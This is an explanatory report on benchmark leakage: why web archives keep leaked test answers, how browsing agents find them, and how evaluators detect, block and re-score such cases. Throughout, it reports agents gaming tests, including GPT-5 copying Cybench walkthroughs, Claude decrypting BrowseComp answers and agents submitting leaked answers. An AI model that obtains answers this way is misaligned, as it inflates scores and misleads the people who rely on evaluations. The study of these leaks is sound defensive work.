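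The Internet Archive has responded to the publishers by restricting bulk downloads and working with Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to monitor bots. These measures make it harder to build a training corpus from the archive, but they probably do much less to stop an agent from opening a single page during a test.

### Why Common Crawl does not edit its files

The nonprofit Common Crawl has been copying the public web since 2007 and gives the copies away. It collects several billion new pages a month, according to Common Crawl (2025), and researchers have cited its data in more than 10,000 papers. A Mozilla Foundation report describes how widely AI developers have trained on its data. The page with the bakery answer is copied if Common Crawl's program visits while the page is up, and a page that stays up for a year may be in several crawls.

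Common Crawl stores its pages in WARC (Web ARChive) files, a format that libraries also use. A WARC file is a sequence of records. Each record contains what a web server sent to the crawler, preceded by a header with details such as the address, the date and the record's length. A separate index lists where each record starts, so a user who wants one page can fetch just that part of the file.

Suppose the record for the homework-help page takes up 9,000 bytes. If Common Crawl cut it out, every later record in the file would start 9,000 bytes earlier, and the index would point to the wrong place for all of them. Replacing it with a blank record of the same length would keep the positions intact, but the file would no longer match the copies that researchers have already downloaded, or any checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) they use to confirm they have the same data.

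In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, says that editing Common Crawl's published files would break their integrity, so they are left unchanged. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools and indices.

Common Crawl could remove a record by writing a new file without it and rebuilding the index to match. The difficulty is the work involved, together with the value of keeping the archive stable. A newspaper may have millions of articles scattered across many petabytes, but a leaked benchmark that was online for a few months might be in only a handful of files. Rewriting those would be a modest job if Common Crawl were willing to do it.

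### The dispute with publishers

PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises Alex Reisner's November 2025 investigation in The Atlantic into what happened after publishers asked Common Crawl to remove their content. The New York Times asked for its articles to be removed in July 2023 and said publicly in November 2023 that Common Crawl had complied, but Reisner found many of the articles still in the archive. In December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, that about half of its members' content was gone. Some other publishers heard that removal was 50, then 70, then 80 percent complete. Reisner found no sign in the files' timestamps that anyone had modified a content file since 2016.

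Common Crawl's search tool made the problem harder to notice. A search for the Times' website returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained Times articles. Reisner found the same false result for more than 1,000 other domains in several crawls. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that its articles were gone.

Skrenta replied on the day of publication and denied lying to anyone. He wrote that a "no captures" result reflects how Common Crawl generates its indices, not what it stores, and that nobody had ever called removal instant or complete. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether Common Crawl was candid, not whether the old copies still exist. Its lawyer's percentages are hard to reconcile with a format that Skrenta himself describes as immutable. Either way, an empty search result does not prove that the crawl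 no longer contains a benchmark's leaked items.

Removing a page from Common Crawl's index makes search-time contamination less likely, because an agent without an older copy of the index would have to search through enormous files to find the page. The risk of training-time contamination from past crawls is almost unchanged, since a developer building a training corpus can read the files from beginning to end without the index and will still collect the page.

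Common Crawl has also tried to reach those developers through an opt-out registry, a list of every legal request it had received. It published the registry in September 2025 because many people who use its data did not know about the requests. The list includes the BBC, the Financial Times and Reuters, and a single entry from a trade association covers more than 900 news websites, according to Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. The registry helps only if developers check it and filter their data to match. Because it lists website owners, it is also a poor fit for a team whose benchmark is one repository on somebody else's site.

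The publishers have not accepted this arrangement. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, sent Common Crawl a legal letter demanding that it stop collecting members' protected content and remove what it already had. The letter alleged that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was following removal instructions, then said much later that the cost of the technical work had prevented it from doing so. Skrenta declined Tobitt's request for comment on the letter. By then, nearly three years had passed since the Times' first request. A university group with a leaked test has far less leverage than a national newspaper and can expect to wait at least as long, unless a court forces a change.

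### From the crawl into training corpora

Even if Common Crawl rewrote its files, the corpora that developers have already built from them would not change. One is C4, which Google made from Common Crawl and several AI companies have used for training. According to the Rights Alliance, people downloaded it almost 200,000 times in two months from Hugging Face alone. PPC Land counts more than 50 other corpora built from Common Crawl. Their builders filter the data differently, so a leaked test may be missing from one corpus and complete in another.

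*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) measured how well corrections reach corpora of this kind. Part of the study covers retracted papers, which a journal has declared unreliable after publication. They should be an easy case because Retraction Watch, a public database, lists them. Gracia looked for them in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers within Dolma, a larger training corpus.

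Gracia searched the peS2o corpus for the titles and publication years of 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 and found 12,651 matches. Of 150 matches checked, 145 were correct, which implies that the corpus contained about 12,229 of the retracted papers, or nearly one in three. In health and biology, the share was 48 percent. For 115 of the 145 confirmed matches (79 percent), nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction.

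Journals commonly leave a retracted paper online with a notice attached, so this does not test what happens after a host deletes something. The two thirds that were missing should not count as successful removals, since peS2o may never have included them. Two weaknesses of the method are that an AI model made the judgements and that the matching rule fell below its preset threshold on the first check, with 25 of 30 correct. But the 95 percent interval for the unflagged share runs from 72 to 85 percent, so sampling error alone would not change the finding that most were unflagged.

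Information about the retractions was available, but the corpus had not included it with the text. OpenAlex, a free index of research, had flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers in another of Gracia's samples. Gracia proposes adding a field to each document that links to any correction or retraction, so that developers can drop or label the text. A similar field could work for leaked tests, but an owner may announce a benchmark's withdrawal only in a line on a project page, where no corpus builder will see it.

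The same study searched two kinds of corpus for errors that the European Union had officially corrected in its laws. A legal dataset that had taken in the laws as first published still contained 1,989 of the 2,082 errors that Gracia could test (95.5 percent). In a corpus of ordinary web pages, Gracia confirmed copies of at least 124 of 1,764 errors (7 percent), nearly all of them on sites outside the EU's own. The web figure is a minimum, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, a corpus that copies a whole source keeps nearly all of it, while ordinary web pages contain only what people happened to reproduce. A benchmark is most exposed if its complete data file gets into a corpus, because every item then goes in together.

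A model may still learn little from a text in its corpus. Gracia compared a language model trained on the legal dataset with the general model it was built from, expecting the legal model to favour the uncorrected wording more often. The legal model favoured it in 53.0 percent of cases and the general model in 54.6 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why neglected pages vanish and wanted ones survive

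For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Pew Research Center sampled just under a million web pages that had existed between 2013 and 2023 and found that a quarter were gone by October 2023. Most of these were missing from websites that otherwise still worked, and the rest were on sites that had stopped working entirely. Of the pages from 2013, 38 percent had disappeared, compared with 8 percent of those from 2023. Pew counted a page as lost only if the server returned an error that clearly meant it no longer existed, so pages whose contents had changed beyond recognition counted as surviving.

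Social media posts disappear faster. Pew followed nearly 5 million tweets from the spring of 2023, and by mid-June 18 percent were no longer public. Half of the tweets that disappeared did so within six days. About 6 percent of all the tweets disappeared and then came back during the study, for instance because a private account became public again. A leaked answer posted on social media may therefore be gone within a week, but it may also reappear.

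However, Pew sampled its web pages from Common Crawl, so Common Crawl had already copied every page that Pew counted as lost. The 38 percent figure measures how often pages disappear at the source, not the share of texts that nobody can find any more.

Like old datasets, web pages mostly disappear through neglect, such as when a domain name expires or a redesign drops a section that few people visited. A page that people want is just as vulnerable at its original address, but readers have copied it elsewhere, and its text survives as long as any copy remains.

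In a simple model, each copy disappears at a rate of μ per year and gives rise to new copies at a rate of λ per year, independently of the others. If 38 percent of pages disappear in ten years, μ is about 0.048, because e^(−0.48) is about 0.62, the fraction that remains. The text is certain to disappear eventually if λ is no greater than μ. Otherwise, the probability that *n* copies and all their descendants eventually disappear is (μ/λ)ⁿ.

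If people copy a neglected page about once in 50 years, λ is 0.02, and the page will eventually disappear without any effort to remove it. If the bakery benchmark is popular enough that each copy leads to another about every two years, λ is 0.5. A single copy then has about a 10 percent chance that it and every copy descended from it will eventually disappear. With five copies to start, the chance that all of them and their descendants disappear is less than one in 100,000.

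In this model, an owner who wants the benchmark to disappear has to get copies removed faster than people make new ones. At that level of popularity, the average copy would have to last less than two years. Takedowns might achieve this on ordinary websites, but Common Crawl and the Internet Archive intend to keep what they have, so μ is close to zero for their copies. When a newer benchmark replaces an old one, people stop copying the old one and ordinary decay starts to reduce the number of copies, but by then few people still rely on its scores.

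## Measuring what browsing agents can still find

A benchmark owner who has sent every takedown request still doesn't know whether an agent can find the answers. The most direct test is to run an agent on the benchmark with its usual web tools and examine what it retrieves.

### Running the check

The owner of the bakery benchmark would give an agent every item, or a random sample, with the same tools it would have in a real test. The software running the agent would log each search query, the results and their snippets, the text of every page the agent opens, and every command it runs. It should save the page text immediately, because a page may change or disappear before anyone reads the log.

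A program then compares the log with the test items and flags suspicious pages, such as those whose address contains the benchmark's name or that share a long run of words with a question. A person or language model reads each flagged page alongside the item and decides whether the page revealed the answer, "405". The owner can run the affected items again with those pages blocked. If the agent still answers 405, the leak probably made no difference to that item.

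Commercial agents often reveal too little for a full check. Google's Gemini Deep Research provided only the addresses it had visited and summaries of what it found, so Wang and colleagues had to match the questions against those pages and confirm each hit by hand. Their whole study still cost a modest $858 in fees, including $221 for the language model used as a judge and $200 for Gemini, which they tried on only a small sample.

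### What the detectors miss

The simplest detector looks only at web addresses. Han and colleagues flagged a page if its address contained "huggingface" and a short form of the benchmark's name, such as "gpqa" or "hle". This method misses copies on every other site, and copies on Hugging Face under an unrelated name. It can also flag unrelated pages, such as a dataset with "athletes" in its address, because that word contains "hle". Even a correct match doesn't prove that the agent saw an answer, because a repository may keep its questions and answers in separate files.

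Wang and colleagues used a longer list that covers exam-preparation sites, flashcard sites, and addresses containing words such as "quiz" or "test". This list is very broad for medical questions, because the address of an ordinary page about a blood test could match. On one of their benchmarks, MedXpertQA, the list flagged search results for 41 percent of the questions, but the agent found a leaked answer for only about 1 percent.

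Comparing page text with the question works on any site. Wang and colleagues found the longest run of characters that a page shared with the question and divided its length by the question's length, so a full copy scores 1. A reworded or translated copy scores much lower, and an encrypted copy scores close to zero even though an agent may be able to read it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted its answers.

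A language model can judge whether a page gave the answer away. Wang and colleagues told their model to flag a page only if it contained long verbatim passages of the question along with the correct answer. The model was not to flag similar questions with different numbers, so it would pass a page about 500 buns as clean, even though an agent could copy 405 from it. Their counts are therefore probably too low.

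People checked the judge's 39 detections on the MedQA benchmark and found that about 95 percent were right. On a second benchmark, Medbullets, all the detections they checked were right, and the judge found 83 percent of the leaks that people found. But it made only ten detections on all of Medbullets, so the 83 percent is based on at most twelve leaks.

Logs from longer and more varied tasks are harder to judge. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested language models as scanners that read agents' logs and flag faults in the benchmark. One fault was access to the answer, whether from the web, files in the test environment or memory. They compared the scanners with human graders on 333 logs and adjusted the results to represent all 1,081 logs they had scanned for this fault.

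| Scanner | Share of faulty logs it flagged | Share of clean logs it passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% |
| Either of the two | 75% | 80% |

Suppose 30 logs out of 1,000 contain a leaked answer. At these rates, GPT-5.4 would flag 21 of them along with about 155 clean logs, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. A person therefore has to check the flags before anyone reports a leak rate. Human graders can make mistakes too, because long logs full of code are hard to read. Mohl and colleagues warn that their human labels may have missed some cases.

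Logs also can't reliably show where an answer came from if the agent never looked it up. In one hacking task, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that was not in its instructions or in anything its tools had returned. Neither the scanners nor the human grader could determine whether this was a violation or fair use of public knowledge. The problem may be common on some tests. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 correctly answered up to 28 percent of the BrowseComp questions it was given without access to the web or local files.

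### Third-party copies of gated tests

Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published the first detailed measurement in August 2025. They tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions). They chose Perplexity because its interface let them block particular sites and filter pages by date.

| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
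|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 84 of 2,500 (3.36%) | 52 of 4,326 (1.20%) | 42 of 1,792 (2.34%) |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 86 of 2,497 (3.44%) | 48 of 4,326 (1.11%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.90%) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 80 of 2,379 (3.36%) | 43 of 4,326 (0.99%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.15%) |

Each figure is the number of runs in which the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face. The GPQA figures cover four runs of every question. The copies of the two gated benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, were ungated uploads by other users. In one log, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, then found a different one in such a copy and submitted that instead, which was correct.

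On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on questions where it had retrieved a copy of the evaluation data than on the others. For Sonar Deep Research, the difference was more than 20 points. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got every such question right, about 7 points above their accuracy on the rest. That difference was not statistically significant, because few questions were affected and the agents already scored highly on the others.

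These comparisons could mislead if questions with easily found copies are also easier to answer. Han and colleagues therefore ran the affected questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 percent. The questions were the same in both runs, so their difficulty can't explain the fall. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the agents gained from the copies.

On GPQA, by contrast, accuracy was no higher when an agent had retrieved a copy, and in some cases it was slightly lower. Scores also hardly changed when the agents had no web access, so the models could apparently answer most of the questions unaided, which leaves little for a leaked answer to add. The repeat run did show some benefit for Sonar Deep Research, so the null result holds overall but not for every agent.

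Han and colleagues also compared results across the full benchmarks under five search settings:

- normal search
- no search
- search without Hugging Face
- search of Hugging Face only
- search limited to pages from before the benchmark's release

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high with normal search as with none, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. The date limit lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA but left them well above the scores without search. Pages published after the release seem to have helped, and some of them may have held copies on other sites. But the drop under the date limit doesn't measure the size of the leak, because newer pages also include legitimate sources and Perplexity's filter can let through undated pages.

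The team also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues suspect that those agents' tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, a tool update could give the agents access to the leaked data. The web has also changed since the tests, because the team asked for several of the copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed or gated.

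### Medical exam questions

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues reported results for six medical benchmarks. They expected medical benchmarks to be badly exposed because students and teachers have been copying exam questions since long before anyone tested AI agents. Their main agent was Tongyi Deep Research, an open model from Alibaba whose full search record they could read. For MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU, they used only the longer half of the questions, because short ones tend to test simple recall.

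The table uses their counts for the most serious of their three levels of exposure, a page with both the question and its answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found | Accuracy where found | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 94.9% | 84.7% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 88.9% | 75.8% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97.1% | 91.1% |
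| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 23.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 73.9% | 40.3% |

The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams. Wang and colleagues write that once the agent has a leaked answer, its accuracy exceeds 95 percent, however difficult the task. That is roughly true of the three older benchmarks, but on MedXpertQA the agent still got about a quarter of the questions wrong when it had a leaked answer.

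Websites sometimes list the options in a different order from the evaluation, so an agent can find the right answer and still get the question wrong by copying its letter. Wang and colleagues saw agents make this mistake and then correct it one or two steps later.

They also tracked the agent's provisional answer at each step. On MedMCQA, the answer was correct 19 percent of the time just before the agent found a leaked answer and 79 percent of the time just after. The 19 percent figure is artificially low because steps with no provisional answer counted as wrong. In a separate statistical model that accounted for when the agent saw each leak, the agent was about 2.3 times as likely to reach the correct answer at any given step after seeing the leak.

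Weaker exposure had no such consistent effect. When search results only pointed to the benchmark, accuracy was higher on four benchmarks and lower on two. On MedMCQA, the agent got only 62 percent right when it had found the wording of the question without the answer. Hard questions probably kept the agent searching for longer, which gave it more chances to come across a copy. Seeing the wording is unlikely to have made it less accurate.

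This is a problem for the study's main comparison, which depends on questions with and without a leak being about equally difficult. If leaks are more common for hard questions, the 10-point gap on MedMCQA understates how much the leaked answers helped. The gap overstates it if easier, well-known questions have more copies online. Running the same questions with the leaked pages blocked, as Han and colleagues did, would separate the effect of the leaks from that of question difficulty.

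The headline finding that contamination can inflate a score by up to 4 percent comes from 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8 percent on the full set and 20.8 percent on the questions where the search results showed no sign of the benchmark. But it found actual answers to only three of the 149. Even if it would otherwise have missed all three, those answers added only about 2 points to its overall score.

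Wang and colleagues also gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial agents. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of them, Step Deep Research for nine, and Valyu Deep Research for none. Valyu draws on curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers, which seems to have kept it away from exam sites. But on PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed abstracts, Valyu found leaked answers to most of a sample of 100 questions. A specialised search tool can therefore be a poor choice for a test built from the sources it searches.

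### Hacking puzzles and software bugs

Agents with a command line can download pages directly, so a record of their web searches may not show the leaked data they find. CAISI built a language-model tool to read full logs from evaluations it had already run for other purposes. Its staff then checked by hand each case of successful cheating that the tool reported.

On 40 Cybench puzzles, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the web to solve a puzzle, and one such case for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs of the puzzle, searched them for the letters that mark the format of the secret string, and submitted the match. The tool found no such cases for any other model, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

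In two of its runs on 498 bugs from SWE-bench Verified (0.4 percent), o3 solved the task after reading a newer version of the software. CAISI found no such case for GPT-5 or the other models. Claude Opus 4 opened some later changes in a project's history, but not the fix for the bug it was working on.

These counts are too small to rank the models, and the number of attempts at each Cybench puzzle varied by model. CAISI also warns that its tool may have missed cases. Still, the two models that succeeded on Cybench were among the newest and most capable in the sample, so a clean result for an old agent is weak evidence about its successors. That is a reason to repeat the check with each new agent, and OpenAI has since replaced both models.

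Detecting no leaked answers also means little if the sample is small. Suppose the agent finds a leaked answer in a fraction *r* of runs, and the detector catches a fraction *s* of those. The chance of detecting nothing in *n* independent runs is (1 − *rs*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that *r* is below some limit, an evaluator needs enough runs without a detection to bring this chance, with *r* set to that limit, down to 5 percent.

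Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a rate of 5 percent takes about 75 logs if human graders catch 80 percent of cases, or about 120 if a scanner catches half. Most of the rates Han and colleagues found were below 5 percent, and ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes about 375 logs with the human graders or 600 with the scanner. Cybench has only 40 puzzles. Running each one 15 times would produce 600 logs but would not fully solve the problem, because an agent that finds no walkthrough for a puzzle once will probably find none the next time.

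### Agents released in 2026

Pang and colleagues published the most recent measurement in October 2026. They ran five open-weight agents on BrowseComp, first with ordinary web access and then with known leak sources blocked and local files restricted. They counted a leak only if a pattern match flagged the agent's search or page request and a language model confirmed that the returned text closely matched the question. Some agents found the reference answers, and others found records of how earlier agents had solved the same questions.

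| Agent | Share of runs with a leak | Accuracy on those, open web | Accuracy on those, leaks blocked | Fall in total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 points |

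The agents differed in how often they found leaks and how much they gained from them. Apodex-mini found more leaks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its score fell less when the leaks were blocked because it could answer most of those questions without them.

Pang and colleagues were also presenting their own agent, Glasseeker-9B, which scored 61.6 percent. Agents-A1 scored higher on the open web, at 63.4 percent, but fell behind with 58.3 percent when the leaks were blocked. No other agents in the comparison changed places. The team therefore had an interest in the result, and it reports no leak rate for its own agent. But it has released its code, so others can repeat the test.

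The rates in this table are higher than most that Han and colleagues found a year earlier, but that doesn't establish a trend, since the benchmarks, agents and detectors were all different. The results for five open-weight agents also may not apply to the leading closed ones.

Some evidence about closed agents comes from developers' own corrections. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an improved detector found three more cases of cheating on Humanity's Last Exam, which lowered the model's score from 53.1 to 53.0 percent. On BrowseComp, the detector found three more cases for a single agent and eleven for a team of agents. Anthropic marked the single agent's three answers wrong. It reran the team's eleven without the leaked pages, and the agents still answered eight correctly. Marking all eleven wrong would have lowered the team's score almost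 four times as much as the rerun did.

### How much a leak adds to a score

A leak raises the total score only through the items on which an agent finds an answer it would otherwise have missed. If *c* is the share of items for which it finds a leaked answer, and *a*₁ and *a*₀ are its accuracy on those items with and without the leak, the leak adds

*c* × (*a*₁ − *a*₀)

to the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research found copies for 3.36 percent of the questions and was about 20 points more accurate on them. If the whole difference came from the leak, it added 0.0336 × 20, or about 0.67 points. On the full set of 2,500 questions, that is 84 affected questions and about 17 extra correct answers. With the figure of 15 from the blocking experiment, taken as percentage points, the leak added about 0.5 points.

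The same calculation gives about 2.5 points for MedMCQA, if the leaked questions were as hard as the others. For Agents-A1 on BrowseComp, it gives 0.112 × 45.1, or 5.05 points, which matches the drop that Pang and colleagues measured.

Leaked answers can raise an agent's score only on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Gemini Deep Research found leaked answers to 60 of 100 MedQA questions, the highest rate of any agent on that test. But it scored 97 percent with web search off, so the leaks could have added at most 3 points. With search on, it scored 99 percent. Hard benchmarks leave more room for inflation, and they are the ones developers use to show that a new model is better than the last.

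An extra 0.67 points from leaks hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether an agent can answer a quarter of Humanity's Last Exam or half of it. It is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 1.7 points either way for a score of 25 percent on 2,500 questions. A larger test would shrink that margin, but leaks would inflate the score by just as much if they affected the same share of items.

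Small gains from leaks matter more when people rank models. Only the difference between two agents' gains can change their order, because equal gains leave it unchanged. Han and colleagues note that o3 beat o4-mini by only 2.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam. A 0.67-point difference in gains would not reverse that result, but a difference as large as Agents-A1's 5-point gain on BrowseComp would.

Leaked solutions affect scores most on benchmarks with few tasks. If an agent tries each of the 40 Cybench puzzles once, a single solution copied from a walkthrough adds 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the gap between o3 and o4-mini on Humanity's Last Exam.

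## Blocking leaked copies during a test and re-scoring

If the homework-help site refuses to delete the page with the bakery answer, the evaluator can leave it online and stop the agent from reading it. The evaluator doesn't need anyone's consent to do this, because they control the software that connects the agent to the web. But the block protects only that evaluator's test, so anyone else who runs the benchmark has to set up their own.

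Evaluators have four main ways to do this.

| Method | What it stops | What it lets through | Cost in realism | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Known pages and sites | Copies that nobody has listed yet | Small, unless it blocks whole sites | A new entry for each copy found |
| Text filter | Any page with a chosen phrase, on any site | Copies without the phrase | Small for a rare phrase | Little |
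| Date cutoff | Pages dated after the leak | Undated or edited pages, and older leaks | Grows as the web moves on | Little |
| Fixed offline collection | Everything outside the collection | Leaked copies saved by mistake | Large, because the live web is gone | Heavy at first, then little |

### Address blocklists and text filters

Anthropic published the list of 27 patterns it used to block web pages when testing Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. The software converts each web address to lower case, removes the slashes, and blocks the page if the converted address contains any of the patterns. It checks both search results and the pages an agent tries to open, so an agent can't get around the list by following a link from a permitted page.

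Some of the patterns cover whole sites, including Hugging Face and several sites where students share answers and documents. Others cover a single page, such as the paper that introduced the benchmark, a post on X, or a thread on the technology forum Hacker News. Anthropic's staff probably added the single-page patterns as they came across each page.

A list built this way can't include copies nobody has found yet. For example, Anthropic had to extend its BrowseComp blocklist before rerunning the eleven problems where its improved detector had found leaks.

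Blocking a whole site also catches future copies there, but it removes legitimate pages. Hugging Face, which Han and colleagues blocked in their experiment, hosts documentation that an agent might need for a question about machine learning. Short patterns such as "last-exam", which is on Anthropic's list, can also block unrelated pages, like a student's blog post with "my-last-exam" in its address.

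When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp in July 2026, it combined 14 address patterns with a text filter that blocked any search result or page containing the word "browsecomp". The text filter catches a mirror on an unknown site if the copy names the benchmark. It also blocks news stories and papers about BrowseComp, but this loses little because the questions are about other things.

The same kind of filter would miss the homework-help page if the page quotes the bakery question and its answer, 405, without naming the benchmark. The evaluator could instead block every page that shares a long run of words with a test item, though reworded and translated copies would still get through. If an outside company runs the search tool, the evaluator would also have to give that company the questions, which could leak them again.

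### Date cutoffs

Suppose the owner released the bakery benchmark on 1 March. An evaluator who hides every page published from that day on excludes all copies of the released files without having to find them.

Filtering by date works only if the dates are right. Undated pages can get through, as they can with Perplexity's filter. A page can also keep its original date when its contents change, so a forum thread from January may contain an answer that someone added in June. A cutoff at the release date also doesn't block answers that were already online, such as the walkthroughs of Cybench's puzzles.

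A date cutoff hides more of the web as time passes. BrowseComp appeared in April 2025, so by December 2026 a cutoff at its release would hide more than a year and a half of new pages. This loss may be acceptable for questions about settled facts, but a test of whether agents can follow current events can't use a cutoff at all.

Dates are more reliable when agents search a saved copy of the web than when a search engine filters results by date. In one test in *CORE* (2026), a paper on search agents, agents answer 232 questions derived from BrowseComp by searching about 6.1 million English Wikipedia articles as they stood on 1 November 2023. BrowseComp did not exist then, so the articles can't include copies of it.

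### A fixed collection of pages

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the live web with 100,195 saved documents. BrowseComp itself supplies only questions and answers, so the team had to find pages that supported each answer. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to search for evidence. People then checked that the pages justified every clue in the question, and looked for more evidence where the pages fell short.

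The team kept 830 of the 1,266 questions. It dropped 124 for which the model supplied no usable evidence, 137 whose cited pages could not all be saved, and 175 that failed the human check. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours on the work. The team also added pages that looked relevant but did not support the answer, so that the agent would still have to search. On average, each question has about six pages of evidence and 76 of these distractors.

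When a team tests agents on a saved collection of web pages, a mirror posted after the pages were saved can't affect the test. The team might save a leaked copy by mistake, but it can search the collection for test items and remove any it finds, which nobody can do with the whole web. Every team that uses the collection also gets the same pages. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, notes that the changing results of live search limit controlled, repeatable testing.

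However, the evaluator now has to supply a search engine, and the choice strongly affects the scores. GPT-5 scored 55.9 percent with BM25, a traditional method that matches keywords, and 70.1 percent with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model that compares texts by meaning. The choice can also change which model ranks higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.5 points higher than GPT-4.1 with BM25, but almost 7 points lower with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

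A collection of a hundred thousand documents is also tiny compared with the web. Chen, Ma and colleagues enlarged it to about 9.8 million and concluded that their comparisons still held. But they repeated the full test with only two models, neither of which had scored above 11 percent on the original collection, so the result provides little evidence about strong agents. One of the two, Qwen3-32B, fell from 10.4 to 7.1 percent with the meaning-based engine.

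Later work has used much larger collections. *CORE* also reports a test that uses the BrowseComp-Plus questions with ClimbMix, a general web corpus of 553 million documents. Its builders did not choose the pages to fit the questions, so the search is more realistic, but the corpus may lack evidence for some answers and could contain leaked copies that a curated collection would exclude.

### Two ways to correct a score

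Evaluators often discover a leak only after the test. They can then mark the affected answers wrong or rerun those problems with the leaked pages blocked. Anthropic used both methods in March 2026 when it corrected the BrowseComp scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column below shows what each score would have been if Anthropic had marked every flagged answer wrong.

| Model and set-up | Problems flagged | First score | Correction | Corrected score | All flagged marked wrong |
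|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | 83.97% | Marked wrong | 83.73% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | Run again, 8 correct | 86.57% | 85.94% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | 74.72% | Marked wrong | 74.01% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | Run again, 5 correct | 82.07% | 81.75% |

For the team of Opus 4.6 agents, the second run removed three of the 1,099 correct answers, lowering the score by 0.24 points. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it by 0.87 points.

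Across the two models, the teams of agents solved 13 of the 22 flagged problems on a second run without the leaks. Marking all 22 answers wrong would have denied them credit for problems they could solve honestly, so a second run gives a score closer to the one they would have had if the leak had never happened. It takes more compute, and an agent may fail by bad luck on a problem it would usually solve, but with only 11 of 1,266 problems rerun, such failures hardly affect the total.

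If the agents lost six of the 11 answers, Sonnet's score should have fallen to 82.15 percent, but the published figure is 82.07 percent, which implies a loss of seven. Another answer may have changed when Anthropic graded the results again, but the change log contains no explanation for the difference.

Using different correction methods for single agents and teams also distorts the comparison between them. Opus 4.6 scored 2.84 points higher with several agents than with one, both before and after the corrections. If Anthropic had marked all flagged answers wrong for both, the lead would have been 2.21 points. That 0.63-point difference is larger than the change either correction made to its own score. Anthropic also rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up, so the single-agent results for smaller computing budgets may still include leaked answers.

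When Anthropic tested teams of Opus 5 agents in July, it counted every flagged problem as wrong. The best team scored 93.6 percent. Opus 4.6 scored 86.57 percent under a less strict method, so the difference in methods can't explain Opus 5's higher score.

### What a score under blocking measures

Blocking may lower an agent's score by removing leaked answers or by removing legitimate pages the agent needed. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports an extreme case of the second effect.

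The study tested six models on BrowseComp-Plus after removing every page that supported a correct answer, which left only irrelevant or misleading pages. The removed pages were evidence that an honest search should find, not leaks. The agents could search as usual but had no access to the live internet, even through their code-execution tool.

The study counted a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct. By this measure, the models solved an average of 6.2 percent of the questions with search, compared with 26.1 percent without any tools. All six did worse with search. MiniMax M2.5 had the largest drop, from 44.5 to 8.0 percent, and the smallest drop was 13.9 points.

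*LiveBrowseComp* attributes this to how the agents search. They tend to guess an answer from memory and then look for confirmation. If they find none, the misleading pages can lead them to abandon a correct guess. This fits the search logs, where more than half of each examined model's queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved page.

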